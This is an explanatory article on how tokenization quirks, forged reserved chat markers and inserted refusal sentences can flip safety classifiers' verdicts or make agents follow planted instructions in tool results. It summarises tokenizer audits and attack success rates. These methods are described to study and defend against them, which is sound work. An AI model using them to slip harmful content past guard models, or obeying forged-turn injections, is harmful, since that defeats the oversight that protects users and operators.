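# Can inserted tokens flip the verdicts of safety classifiers and content moderation systems?

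## How a safety classifier turns text into a verdict

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Chatbot companies run classifiers alongside the model that writes the answers, and online platforms run them on posts and comments. Both use the labels to decide which messages to let through. Engineers call a classifier that is itself a language model a guard model. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The safeguard is faulty if someone can change the label by inserting a few stray characters or tokens without making the content more or less harmful.

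This fault is possible because a classifier never works on the text as a person sees it. A moderation system takes in a string of characters, may clean it, splits it into tokens, wraps it in a template and runs a model on the result. The model produces a score, a rule compares the score with a threshold, and other software acts on the outcome. For example, a programmer who wants to stop a program that hangs might write "How do I kill a tokenizer process?" The message is harmless, but it contains "kill", a word that often appears in harmful requests.

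### From characters to tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, and each token has a numeric identifier in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's documentation page *Tokenizer* describes how text is converted into tokens in four steps. A normaliser first makes the raw string more uniform, typically by lowercasing it or converting variant Unicode characters to a standard form. A pre-tokenizer then splits the string into words, and a subword model breaks the words into pieces and looks up their identifiers. Finally, a post-processor adds any extra tokens the model requires. Hugging Face's *Components* lists the normaliser as optional, so some models receive text that has not been normalised.

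Many small classifiers still build on BERT, a 2018 Google model. Its tokenizer turns the example into nine tokens: "how", "do", "i", "kill", "a", "token", "izer", "process" and the question mark. The vocabulary has no entry for "tokenizer", so the tokenizer splits the word into two subwords. The post-processor then adds a classification marker (identifier 101) at the start and a separator (identifier 102) at the end, so the model receives eleven numbers. A tokenizer normally produces only one such sequence for a given string, called the canonical tokenization.

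The two markers are reserved tokens, also called special tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as vocabulary entries with a structural rather than a linguistic meaning, and lists others that mark the start or end of a sequence, or the start of a user's turn. The tokenizer never splits them into smaller pieces. Who can insert one into an input depends on how the surrounding software treats typed text.

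### The template around the message

Chat models need input that marks where one message stops and the next begins. A chat template provides these marks by wrapping messages in a fixed pattern of reserved tokens and text before a model reads them. In one common format, the example becomes a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the question, a marker that closes the turn, and the opening of the assistant's turn, from which the model continues. Formats vary a good deal. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models that were fine-tuned from the same base but use different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

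The same guide warns against duplicated markers, an ordinary engineering mistake that happens when both the template and the tokenizer add a start-of-sequence token. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to turn off the tokenizer's additions when they studied the internals of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in *Unread or Unenforced?*, because a second start token would have shifted every position by one.

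A guard model's template contains much more than the conversation. The original *Llama Guard* (2023) lists and describes its harm categories in the prompt. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a prompt containing a task definition, safety policies, categories, the dialogue and the required output format. So the user's text sits inside a longer text that the operator wrote, and only delimiters (characters, strings or reserved tokens that mark the parts of an input) separate the two.

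### Inside the model

Nearly all of these classifiers are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token identifier with a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions by adding a weighted average of vectors derived from them, using weights that the model computes and that sum to one. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output to the vector there.

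An inserted token can change the attention weights even if it has no meaning. The weights sum to one, so any weight given to the new token leaves less for the others. The new token also increases the distance between the tokens on either side of it, and attention depends partly on distance.

In a generative model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model therefore forms its verdict at the end of the prompt, several template tokens after the user's last word, from the information that attention has carried there. Zhang and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's text and the last token of the whole prompt, at the input to each of 32 layers. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers that test what a model's internal vectors encode.

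### Kinds of classifier

Encoder classifiers, such as those built on BERT or its successor ModernBERT, process each token using all the others, both before and after it. A small output layer then computes a score, often from the vector at the classification marker. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) traces their use from early BERT-based safety classifiers to PangolinGuard, a ModernBERT model that detects prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). *GLiNER Guard* (2026) attributes their appeal to speed and cost, since a guard that generates text is slower and more expensive to run on all traffic.

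Generative guard models output their verdict as a word. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while Qwen3Guard outputs one of three levels (safe, controversial, unsafe) and names a category. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard generates no text and instead uses two classification heads, which are small output layers on the model's last hidden vector. One head classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies each token of the response. The Qwen Team trained the prompt head only at the reserved token that closes the user's turn, so the verdict on the prompt is computed at a structural marker.

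Probes classify text from the internal vectors of the model they protect, so they don't need a separate language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind. It takes the dot product of each token's vector with a learned direction, averages the results over all tokens, adds a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Google has put probes from this line of work into Gemini. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured about 4 extra milliseconds per input for a probe that shares the protected model's computation, compared with 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

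### The classifier and the model's own refusal

Developers also train the protected model to refuse harmful requests. The model writes its refusal as text, unlike a classifier's verdict, which is a label that other software acts on. Kramár and colleagues explain that providers want a classifier as well because current refusal training techniques are not robust enough on their own.

A classifier and the model it protects can disagree. The classifier may pass a request that the model then refuses, or block one that the model would have answered harmlessly. Even a probe, which shares the protected model's vectors, gives a separate verdict. Fooling a classifier therefore does not necessarily produce a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues measure only the defence and draw no conclusion about how a generating model would respond to the same prompts.

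### The arithmetic of a verdict

Before a generative guard writes its verdict, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn the logits of the two label tokens into a probability by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. Suppose that a guard, misled by the word "kill", gives the example a logit of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe":

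p(unsafe) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the gap between the two logits. Here the gap is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. The guard flags a message when this probability reaches the threshold, so it flags this one at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose an edit, such as a few meaningless characters added at the end, lowers the gap by 1.6 to −0.1. The probability falls to about 0.48, and the guard lets the message through. Wang and Li offer preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The guard would still flag the edited message at 0.3, but not at 0.5 or 0.7.

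| Threshold | Verdict at 0.82 | Verdict at 0.48 | Drop in the gap needed to change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | unsafe | unsafe | more than 2.35 |
| 0.5 | unsafe | safe | more than 1.50 |
| 0.7 | unsafe | safe | more than 0.65 |

A verdict flip is a change in the classifier's label caused by an edit that does not change how harmful the content is. The edit causes a flip at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 but not at 0.3, although the score moves by the same amount in each case. A flip can occur whether or not the original label was correct. The programmer's question was harmless, so "unsafe" was a false positive, which the flip happened to correct. If a harmful request had produced the same logits, the flip would have caused a false negative, in which the classifier passes a harmful input. Most of the security concern is about flips of this kind.

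A guard's score has to be read from the logits at the position where it outputs its label, which is not always the first token. *TWGuard* (2026) takes Llama Guard's score from the first token, but Llama Guard 3 outputs two line breaks before its label under the template that Zhang and colleagues used. Reading the first token there made a guard that blocks almost everything appear to block nothing. Zhang and colleagues now check in every run that the two labels hold nearly all of the probability at the position they read. *Granite Guardian* (2024) accounts for spelling variants of the label by adding up the probabilities of all likely tokens that contain "yes" or "no".

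Threshold tuning seems possible even when a classifier wraps its verdict in fixed text. WildGuard writes fixed words before its verdict, and Zhang and colleagues read its logits after those words. Wang and Li, whose platform competes with Qwen3Guard, argue otherwise for Qwen3Guard, saying its fixed text rules out threshold tuning.

A score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean an 82 per cent chance of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted how often guard models are wrong with confidence above 90 per cent. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in the comparison, made such errors substantially more often than the paper's own model. A wide margin over the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. The margin alone also doesn't show that the verdict will survive an edit, because that depends on how far the edit moves the logits as well.

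### What a lower threshold costs

A threshold of 0.3 can withstand an edit that defeats one of 0.5, but lowering the threshold also produces more false positives. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a BERT classifier with a threshold of 0.48 caught 86 per cent of harmful prompts, and 93 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. At 0.13 it caught all the harmful prompts, but only 63 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. These figures are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, in which case the share of harmless prompts flagged would have risen from 6 to 59 per cent.

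Off-the-shelf guards can block many harmless requests even without any such adjustment. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics through two guards in plain text. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 98 of the harmful requests and 23 of the harmless ones, while WildGuard blocked about 99 and 45. Any count of flips has to start from baselines like these, since a guard that already blocks almost half of the harmless prompts leaves fewer that an edit could turn into false positives.

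No single setting suits every policy. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On Aegis, a benchmark with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Providers often choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for one of their classifiers so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of user conversations.

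### From verdict to action

A moderation system can use a score to block a text, allow it or send it for further checks. The policy in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review when the classifier is too uncertain between its classes, and otherwise allows it. Larger systems work in stages. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe with two thresholds decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the cases in between to a language model. Their best combination used the language model for about 8 per cent of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also used a first stage that needs little compute. It escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, so many false alarms are tolerable at that stage. Their final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

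In a cascade, if an edit lowers the first-stage score only into the middle band, the message goes to a stronger classifier, but if the score falls below the lower threshold, the message skips the second stage. The flip rate for a single classifier therefore does not translate directly into a failure rate for the whole system.

### Three edits that are easy to confuse

People speak loosely of "adding tokens" to an input, but the phrase covers several operations, and each changes something different.

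| Edit | What happens to the string | What happens to the identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reserved token | It may not change at all, if software inserts the identifier directly | A structural entry, such as an end-of-turn marker, appears among the ordinary ones |
| Adding ordinary text | It gains characters, visible or invisible | Ordinary entries appear, and neighbouring words may split differently |
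| Changing the segmentation | It stays the same, character for character | Different ordinary entries spell the same text |

Typing out a marker usually adds ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that current chat systems convert the typed marker into several ordinary tokens, and that only the template adds the single reserved token.

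Retokenization, or changing the segmentation, means encoding the same string as a different valid token sequence. In the example, "tokenizer" could reach the model as "token", "ize" and "r" instead of the canonical "token" and "izer". Neither human readers nor character-level filters can detect the change from the text. Someone who can only type can't directly cause it, because the tokenizer converts the typed string into its canonical sequence.

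Experiments can combine these edits by accident. Inserting a space or an invisible character in the middle of "tokenizer" adds text and also changes how the word is split into tokens. If the verdict then flips, either change could be the cause, and researchers can find out which only by varying one while holding the other fixed.

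## Reserved tokens and text that merely looks like them

The characters used to write a reserved token are easy to confuse with the identifier that the model receives. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the marker that opens a turn has twelve characters. A tokenizer can turn them into one reserved identifier or six ordinary ones, and both sequences decode to identical text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the request, the served text and the audit log look the same in both cases.

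Anyone who can get text into a prompt controls the characters, but the operator controls the identifiers because the tokenizer runs on the operator's server. An outsider can therefore always write text that looks like a marker, but can produce the real marker only if the operator's software converts those characters into its identifier.

### How typed text becomes a reserved token

Developers introduced reserved tokens partly to keep users from typing the markers that structure a chat. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, the company's first chat format used ordinary text for its instruction markers, so a user could type them in a message and break the template. Later versions replaced the markers with new identifiers that users could not insert "simply because they do not exist in the string spectrum".

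Common tokenizer software undoes this separation. It keeps a written form for each reserved token and looks for that form in everything it encodes, including users' messages. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned about this flaw and compared it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command (Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). Even the standard tokenizer for Mistral's own Ministral-3-8B converts typed markers into the real identifiers.

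Edelman and colleagues say that a typed marker becomes ordinary tokens, which is true where the provider has taken precautions. OpenAI's tokenizer library, for example, can reject text that contains a reserved string. But it isn't true by default for open-weight models. Zhan and colleagues tested six markers on vLLM, a widely used program for serving these models. Each marker reached the model as its reserved token, whether it appeared in a user's message or in a tool's output.

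### What an attacker can supply

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, change and aim for. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) assume an attacker who can supply only text, like most people who want to get something past a classifier. This attacker writes one message, or a document that a search step or a tool places in one. The attacker also knows the template and every reserved marker, since anyone can download them with an open-weight model, so a defense can't rely on keeping them secret. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the output of a single tool and can't change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's task or the server's settings.

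Some servers accept token identifiers directly, and both teams ran their experiments this way. An attacker with the same access can insert a reserved token without typing its characters, and can also choose how ordinary words are split into tokens. Yang and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model because no change to a tokenizer can stop someone who bypasses it.

An attacker who has downloaded a guard model's weights has a different kind of advantage. They can run the model in private, see how each edit changes the score, and compute which changes to the input would move it most. But if the real service accepts only text, the attacker still has to find characters that the service's tokenizer will turn into the intended token IDs. Researchers with the weights can also overwrite vectors inside the model. These experiments help explain how the model works, but nobody could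 carry them out by submitting text.

### When a channel is unforgeable

Yang and colleagues give a formal condition for safety against a text-only attacker. Let V be the vocabulary, C the subset of V containing the reserved identifiers that the template uses, and E the encoder that turns message text into identifiers. The channel is unforgeable when

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that the attacker can choose.

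No message t may ever produce one of the template's reserved identifiers. Ordinary tokenizers fail in the simplest case, where t is the written form of a marker, because they use the same function to encode the template, which has to be able to produce reserved tokens, and messages, which should not.

Because of the words "for every", testing can refute the condition with a single string but can never prove it. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variants of real markers, with changes such as different capitals, added spaces, invisible characters and alternative Unicode forms. With default settings, 27.3 per cent of the variants still produced a reserved identifier. A proof has to come from the design of the encoder. The same team proposes a tokenizer repair that supplies one by removing every path from message text to those identifiers.

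The condition covers only token identifiers, so a message can satisfy it and still contain text that looks identical to a marker but is made of ordinary tokens. The more strongly a model responds to such text, the less protection the condition provides.

### Two audits of published tokenizers

Two teams checked in September 2026 how many deployed tokenizers meet this standard. Yang and colleagues started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the repository's own code, which left 256. For each, they passed sample conversations through the template to see which reserved identifiers it used. They were then able to produce one of those identifiers from the text of a user's message on all 256.

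The usual protection is an option called split_special_tokens, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* gives the example of a three-character start marker, which stays whole with the option off and becomes three ordinary tokens with it on. When Yang and colleagues turned the option on, 56.6 per cent of the tokenizers still converted some message text into reserved identifiers.

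The gap exists because the option splits only tokens that the repository has declared "special", and 56.2 per cent of the repositories register at least one of the template's structural tokens without that label. The most common unlabelled tokens mark tool calls, tool results and passages of reasoning. The option failed on 84.7 per cent of the Qwen tokenizers and 72.2 per cent of DeepSeek's, but on none from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

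Zhan and colleagues also examined 400 popular models, grouping those whose tokenizers behave identically into 67 configurations. In 33 of these, the option missed at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could place in a message. These 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64 per cent.

The two headline figures therefore measure different things. Yang and colleagues count repositories and include any reserved identifier that the template uses, while Zhan and colleagues count configurations and include only tool and reasoning markers. Both groups found the same cause and found that turning the option on fully covers Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

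### The same text with different identifiers

An exposed marker matters only if the model treats it differently from ordinary text that looks the same. Earlier experiments had mostly changed a marker's wording, which changes both its characters and its token IDs. Zhan and colleagues changed only the token IDs and kept the characters the same.

They tested agents, which are language models that can call tools such as email or banking software. Each agent has a task from its user and reads a tool result containing a planted instruction. Forged markers make the instruction look like a separate turn of the conversation. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool that the planted instruction names. The test cases came from the InjecAgent benchmark: 400 with instructions to do direct harm and 400 with instructions to steal data.

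The team encoded each case in three ways:

- Reserved: the forged markers keep their reserved identifiers, as under default settings.
- Split: ordinary tokens spell out the same markers, as under the protective option.
- Matched: the markers keep their reserved identifiers, but the encoder breaks ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as in Split.

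The third version is a control. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and an unusual run of extra tokens might change a model's behaviour regardless of what it spells. Since Matched and Split have the same characters and the same number of tokens, a difference between them points to the reserved identifiers. Zhan and colleagues call this difference the identity gap:

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

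Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of cases in which the agent called the attacker's tool. The direct-harm results also include a version that replaces the markers with plain role labels.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain labels | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
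| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |

Across both kinds of instruction, the identity gap was between 39 and 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. The extra tokens had almost no effect, since Reserved and Matched never differed by more than 1.7 points. Llama followed the split markers less often than the plain labels. Moving the extra tokens next to the markers reduced Llama's identity gap, but the gap stayed above 40 points.

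Qwen3-8B behaved differently, with a gap of 8 points for direct harm and close to zero for data theft. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and when the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the direct-harm gap grew to 50 points. Success with the reserved identifiers rose slightly, so they work without the reasoning, but success with the split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent. Qwen seems able to work out from the text alone that a new turn has supposedly begun, but it often needs its reasoning to do so.

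The gap also appeared in a second benchmark, AgentDojo, where agents carried out complete tasks over several turns. It was smaller there, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

An earlier study by Deng and colleagues split markers on Qwen3-8B and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call barely changed, from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result almost exactly and traced it to the choice of measure. The earlier study had kept only cases in which the attack already worked, and the probability in those cases was too close to 100 per cent to show much change. On Llama, the same measure fell by 40 points.

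A guard model's score can hide a change in the same way. If the gap between its two label logits falls from 9 to 7, the probability of "unsafe" stays above 0.999, even though the verdict is considerably closer to flipping.

### Where the identifier gets its force

The identifier is only a row number that determines which learned vector the model loads at that position, so a marker's effect might come from the vector. To test this, Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence the same and replaced the vector at each forged marker. On Llama, the attack succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time with the original vector and 96.1 per cent with the vector of a different reserved token, but only 58.4 per cent with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

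The exact identifier therefore matters less than the kind of vector it selects. On Llama, the vector of the most similar ordinary token also fully restored the attack. This limits what the formal condition can achieve, because an encoder that never produces a reserved identifier may still produce an ordinary token with a similar effect.

Chat training appears to create the preference. Zhan and colleagues compared three chat models with the base models they were trained from. In every pair, the chat model favoured the real marker over its spelled-out copy more than the base model did. None of the base models clearly preferred the real marker, and two leaned towards the copy. A plausible reason is that reserved markers appear in chat training only where a turn really begins or ends, so the model learns to rely on them.

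### How much appearance does by itself

Yang and colleagues asked a similar question and got a very different answer. They gave five chat models simple jobs, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, and planted an instruction to print a particular code in the text the models had to process. The attack counted as a success if the code appeared in the output. They kept the wording of the instruction the same and changed only what came before it.

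The models obeyed 62.4 per cent of the time with no delimiter, 92.8 per cent with a forged turn spelled in ordinary tokens, and 99.9 per cent with the real reserved identifiers. Imitating the delimiter's appearance thus added 30.4 points, while using the real identifiers added only 7.1 more. Misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones, at 93.0 per cent, so the models were responding to the general look of a boundary.

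*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps to explain this. It found that models internally represent text written in the style of one role as that role, even when the markers around it assign another.

The averages hide large differences between models. Ministral-3-8B obeyed the bare instruction in 3.0 per cent of cases, the spelled-out turn in 67.2 per cent and the real turn in every case, so the identifier added 32.8 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed the bare instruction 98 per cent of the time, so neither factor could raise the rate much.

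Removing the reserved identifiers can also make an attack more successful. Yang and colleagues tried a forged system turn, which imitates the operator's instructions. It succeeded in 46.9 per cent of cases with the identifiers and in 68.0 per cent without them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 25.7 to 90.9 per cent. According to the team, the identifiers had moved the planted instruction into a turn of its own. Without them, the same words became part of the message the model was about to answer, and models often obeyed them there. On Qwen3.8-27B, however, removing the identifiers lowered the rate from 100 to 71.3 per cent.

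### Why the two studies weigh the parts differently

Much of the disagreement comes from how much room the identifier had to raise the success rate. Yang and colleagues measured what the identifier adds to text that already looks like the reserved token. The spelled-out turn succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time, so the identifier could add at most 7.2 points, and it added 7.1. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the split markers often failed, so the identifier could add much more.

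The location of the planted instruction also matters. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, it was in the user's message, where chat models normally receive instructions, and nothing told the model to ignore it. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, which normally contains data, so there is less reason for a model to follow it. A reserved marker can lead the model to follow it anyway by making the data look like a new turn.

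Yang and colleagues' other tests support this explanation. In one, they forged a tool result. In another, they added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions inside it.

| Test by Yang and colleagues | With reserved identifiers | Spelled in ordinary tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged user turn, no warning, five models | 99.9 | 92.8 | 7.1 |
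| Forged tool result, no warning, two models | 33.1 | 7.4 | 25.7 |
| Forged user turn after the warning, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Forged user turn after the warning, Ministral-3-8B | 99.0 | 23.3 | 75.7 |
| Forged system turn, no warning, five models | 46.9 | 68.0 | −21.1 |

The warning cut the bare instruction's success rate to 4.1 per cent on Llama and zero on Ministral, but forged turns with real identifiers still worked almost every time. After the warning, nearly all attacks failed on Google's Gemma-4-31B, but gpt-oss-20b still followed almost all of them.

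Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its identifier added 0.3 points in the test without a warning, 48.3 points in the test with one, and 50 to 58 points in the agent experiments. Because the model was the same, the setting must account for most of the difference. The identifier adds little when a model would follow the text anyway, and a great deal when something in the setting, such as a warning, makes the model less likely to follow it.

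Qwen3-8B gets much of its information about turns from how the markers are spelled. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, the attack lost 39 points on that model and less than 10 on every other model they tested.

### What may carry over to guard models

Both studies test chat models and agents, not safety classifiers. Their success rates measure how often a model follows a planted instruction, so they can't be used to estimate how often inserted tokens flip a classifier's verdict.

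The finding that tokenizers are exposed is the easiest to transfer to guard models, because they inherit their tokenizers from chat models. Llama Guard 3 builds on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3Guard on Qwen3, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another guard model. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) checked which added tokens guard tokenizers still keep whole when told to split special ones. A small Llama Guard 3 kept none whole, a small Qwen3Guard kept 12 of 26, and Google's ShieldGemma kept 242 of 249, many of them unused placeholders. The Llama and Qwen counts match those that Zhan and colleagues report for the corresponding chat models.

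Encoder classifiers are probably exposed too. The audits cover only tokenizers with a chat template, but Hugging Face documents the same default for its tokenizers in general. Unless an operator changes this default, a BERT classifier's tokenizer should treat "[SEP]" typed into a comment as the real separator token.

It is much less certain that a guard gives a reserved marker the same weight as a chat model does. The preference for real markers seems to come from chat training, and developers do not always build guards from chat models. *AprielGuard* reports that Meta built Llama Guard 4 by fine-tuning a pre-trained model to classify content. A guard may still learn to rely on the markers during its own training, since its template also places them only at real boundaries. This may be especially likely for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which computes its verdict on a prompt at such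 a marker.

Text that merely looks like a reserved token may matter more for guards than for chat models, because many guard templates separate their parts with plain text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guards that read retrieved documents, includes a prompt that marks the start and end of the conversation with lines of capital letters. The prompt in *DARWIN* (2026), which trains a guard against evolving attacks, puts the task, the safety policy and the user's text into a single user message. Reserved tokens surround that message, but none separates the policy from the user's text.

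An encoder that meets the formal condition would protect only the outer boundary of such a prompt. The inner delimiters have no reserved identifiers, so a typed copy can be identical to the original in characters and tokens. The guard would have to distinguish the copy from the original by position and context.

The fixed-bytes comparison would also work well on guards, with the logit gap between "safe" and "unsafe" as the measure instead of the attack success rate. Kanwat planned to test whether turning off special-token parsing would remove any advantage of real markers on guards, but did not run that part of the benchmark.

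## When inserted text flips a classifier's verdict

Direct tests of safety classifiers have mostly inserted ordinary text rather than reserved tokens. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report one of the most thorough tests in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They took harmful responses and added only a sentence in which the assistant declines to help. The responses were still harmful, but WildGuard changed its verdict on more than half of those it had flagged as harmful.

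### Refusals added to harmful responses

The team tested nine guards from six families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each guard reads a prompt together with a response and labels the response harmful or unharmful. The main test sets were WildGuardTest, with 282 harmful responses, and Aegis2 Test, with 394.

The three refusal sentences came from the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data. One says plainly that the assistant cannot fulfil the request, one adds an apology, and one opens with a greeting. The researchers added each sentence at the start, near the middle or at the end of a response, without splitting or changing the original sentences.

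Any added sentence might change a guard's verdict, so they also tried starting the response with each of three neutral control sentences. The first introduces the requested information, the second says that the topic involves safety considerations, and the third says that Paris is the capital of France. The second is especially useful because it contains safety vocabulary without expressing a refusal.

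The main measure is the detection failure rate (DFR):

DFR(s) = (1/|D|) × Σ max F(x, p, s)

Here D is the set of harmful responses in the test, and s is the position of the added sentence. The sum runs over every response x in D, and the maximum is taken over the three refusal sentences p. F equals 1 if the guard labels x harmful before the edit and unharmful after it, and 0 otherwise. A response therefore counts as a failure if any of the three sentences flips its label.

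WildGuard caught 190 of the 282 harmful responses in their original form. Adding a refusal at the start flipped its verdict on about 106 of those 190, or 56 per cent, while the neutral controls flipped 2. The DFR is lower, at about 38 per cent, because its denominator also includes the 92 responses that WildGuard had originally missed. The apologetic sentence alone produced the full DFR, so the result does not depend on having three attempts.

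The next table gives the results for all nine guards on WildGuardTest, with the added sentence at the start. Figures are percentages of the 282 harmful responses, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Guard | Caught before the edit | Flipped by refusals | Flipped by controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 37.0 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
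| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The neutral-sentence controls matter most for the guards in the lower half of the table. On the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, refusals flipped the verdicts on about 6 per cent of the responses, but neutral sentences flipped about 4 per cent. The difference is only six responses on each model, which is weak evidence that these models are especially sensitive to refusals. On WildGuard, both GuardReasoner models and the small Llama Guard, the effect of refusals is far too large to be explained by the disturbance that any inserted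 sentence causes.

These rates also depend on the wording of the refusal. Across six refusals, the share of responses whose verdict flipped on Qwen3Guard 8B ranged from 0.35 to 8.16 per cent. On GuardReasoner 1B, the DFR rose from 21.7 per cent with three refusals to 28.1 per cent with all six. The DFR is therefore specific to the short list of refusals tested, and a longer list could raise it.

### Position and model size

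The most damaging position differed between guards. WildGuard's DFR on WildGuardTest was 38 per cent with the refusal at the start and about half that elsewhere, but on Aegis2 Test it was between 55 and 59 per cent at all three positions. Llama Guard 3 1B was most sensitive to a refusal at the end of the response, where its DFR on Aegis2 Test was 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent at the start.

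That 39 per cent is lower than WildGuard's 59 per cent at the same position, but the small Llama Guard had caught only 49 per cent of the harmful responses before the insertion. It then lost four in five of those detections, while WildGuard lost seven in ten. Because these flip rates are shares of all harmful responses, a guard that detects few of them can only have a low flip rate. Reports should also give flips as a share of the original detections.

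The published controls cover only insertions at the start of the response, and only on WildGuardTest. Any sentence may have a larger effect when it comes just before the guard's verdict, so these data don't show how much of the effect at the end is specific to refusals.

Smaller models were generally more vulnerable. In the three families with two sizes each, the smaller model's average DFR across all positions and both test sets was higher by 6.3 points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. The larger model had the higher DFR in only two of the eighteen comparisons.

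### A shortcut in the training data

Feng and colleagues explain the flips as the result of a shortcut feature. This is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. They looked for one in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, by counting how its labels for refusal and harm combine. It contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
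|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

All 10,651 refusals are labelled "unharmful". A model that learned only to check for a refusal would label 89 per cent of these examples correctly. In GuardReasoner's training data, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful, and the same rule would be right 93 per cent of the time. Training on such data does little to teach a model that a response can refuse and still do harm.

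The gap probably comes from the way developers produce such data. They often get the unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which usually refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful ones from models without safety training, which usually comply. As a result, few responses refuse and then supply harmful content.

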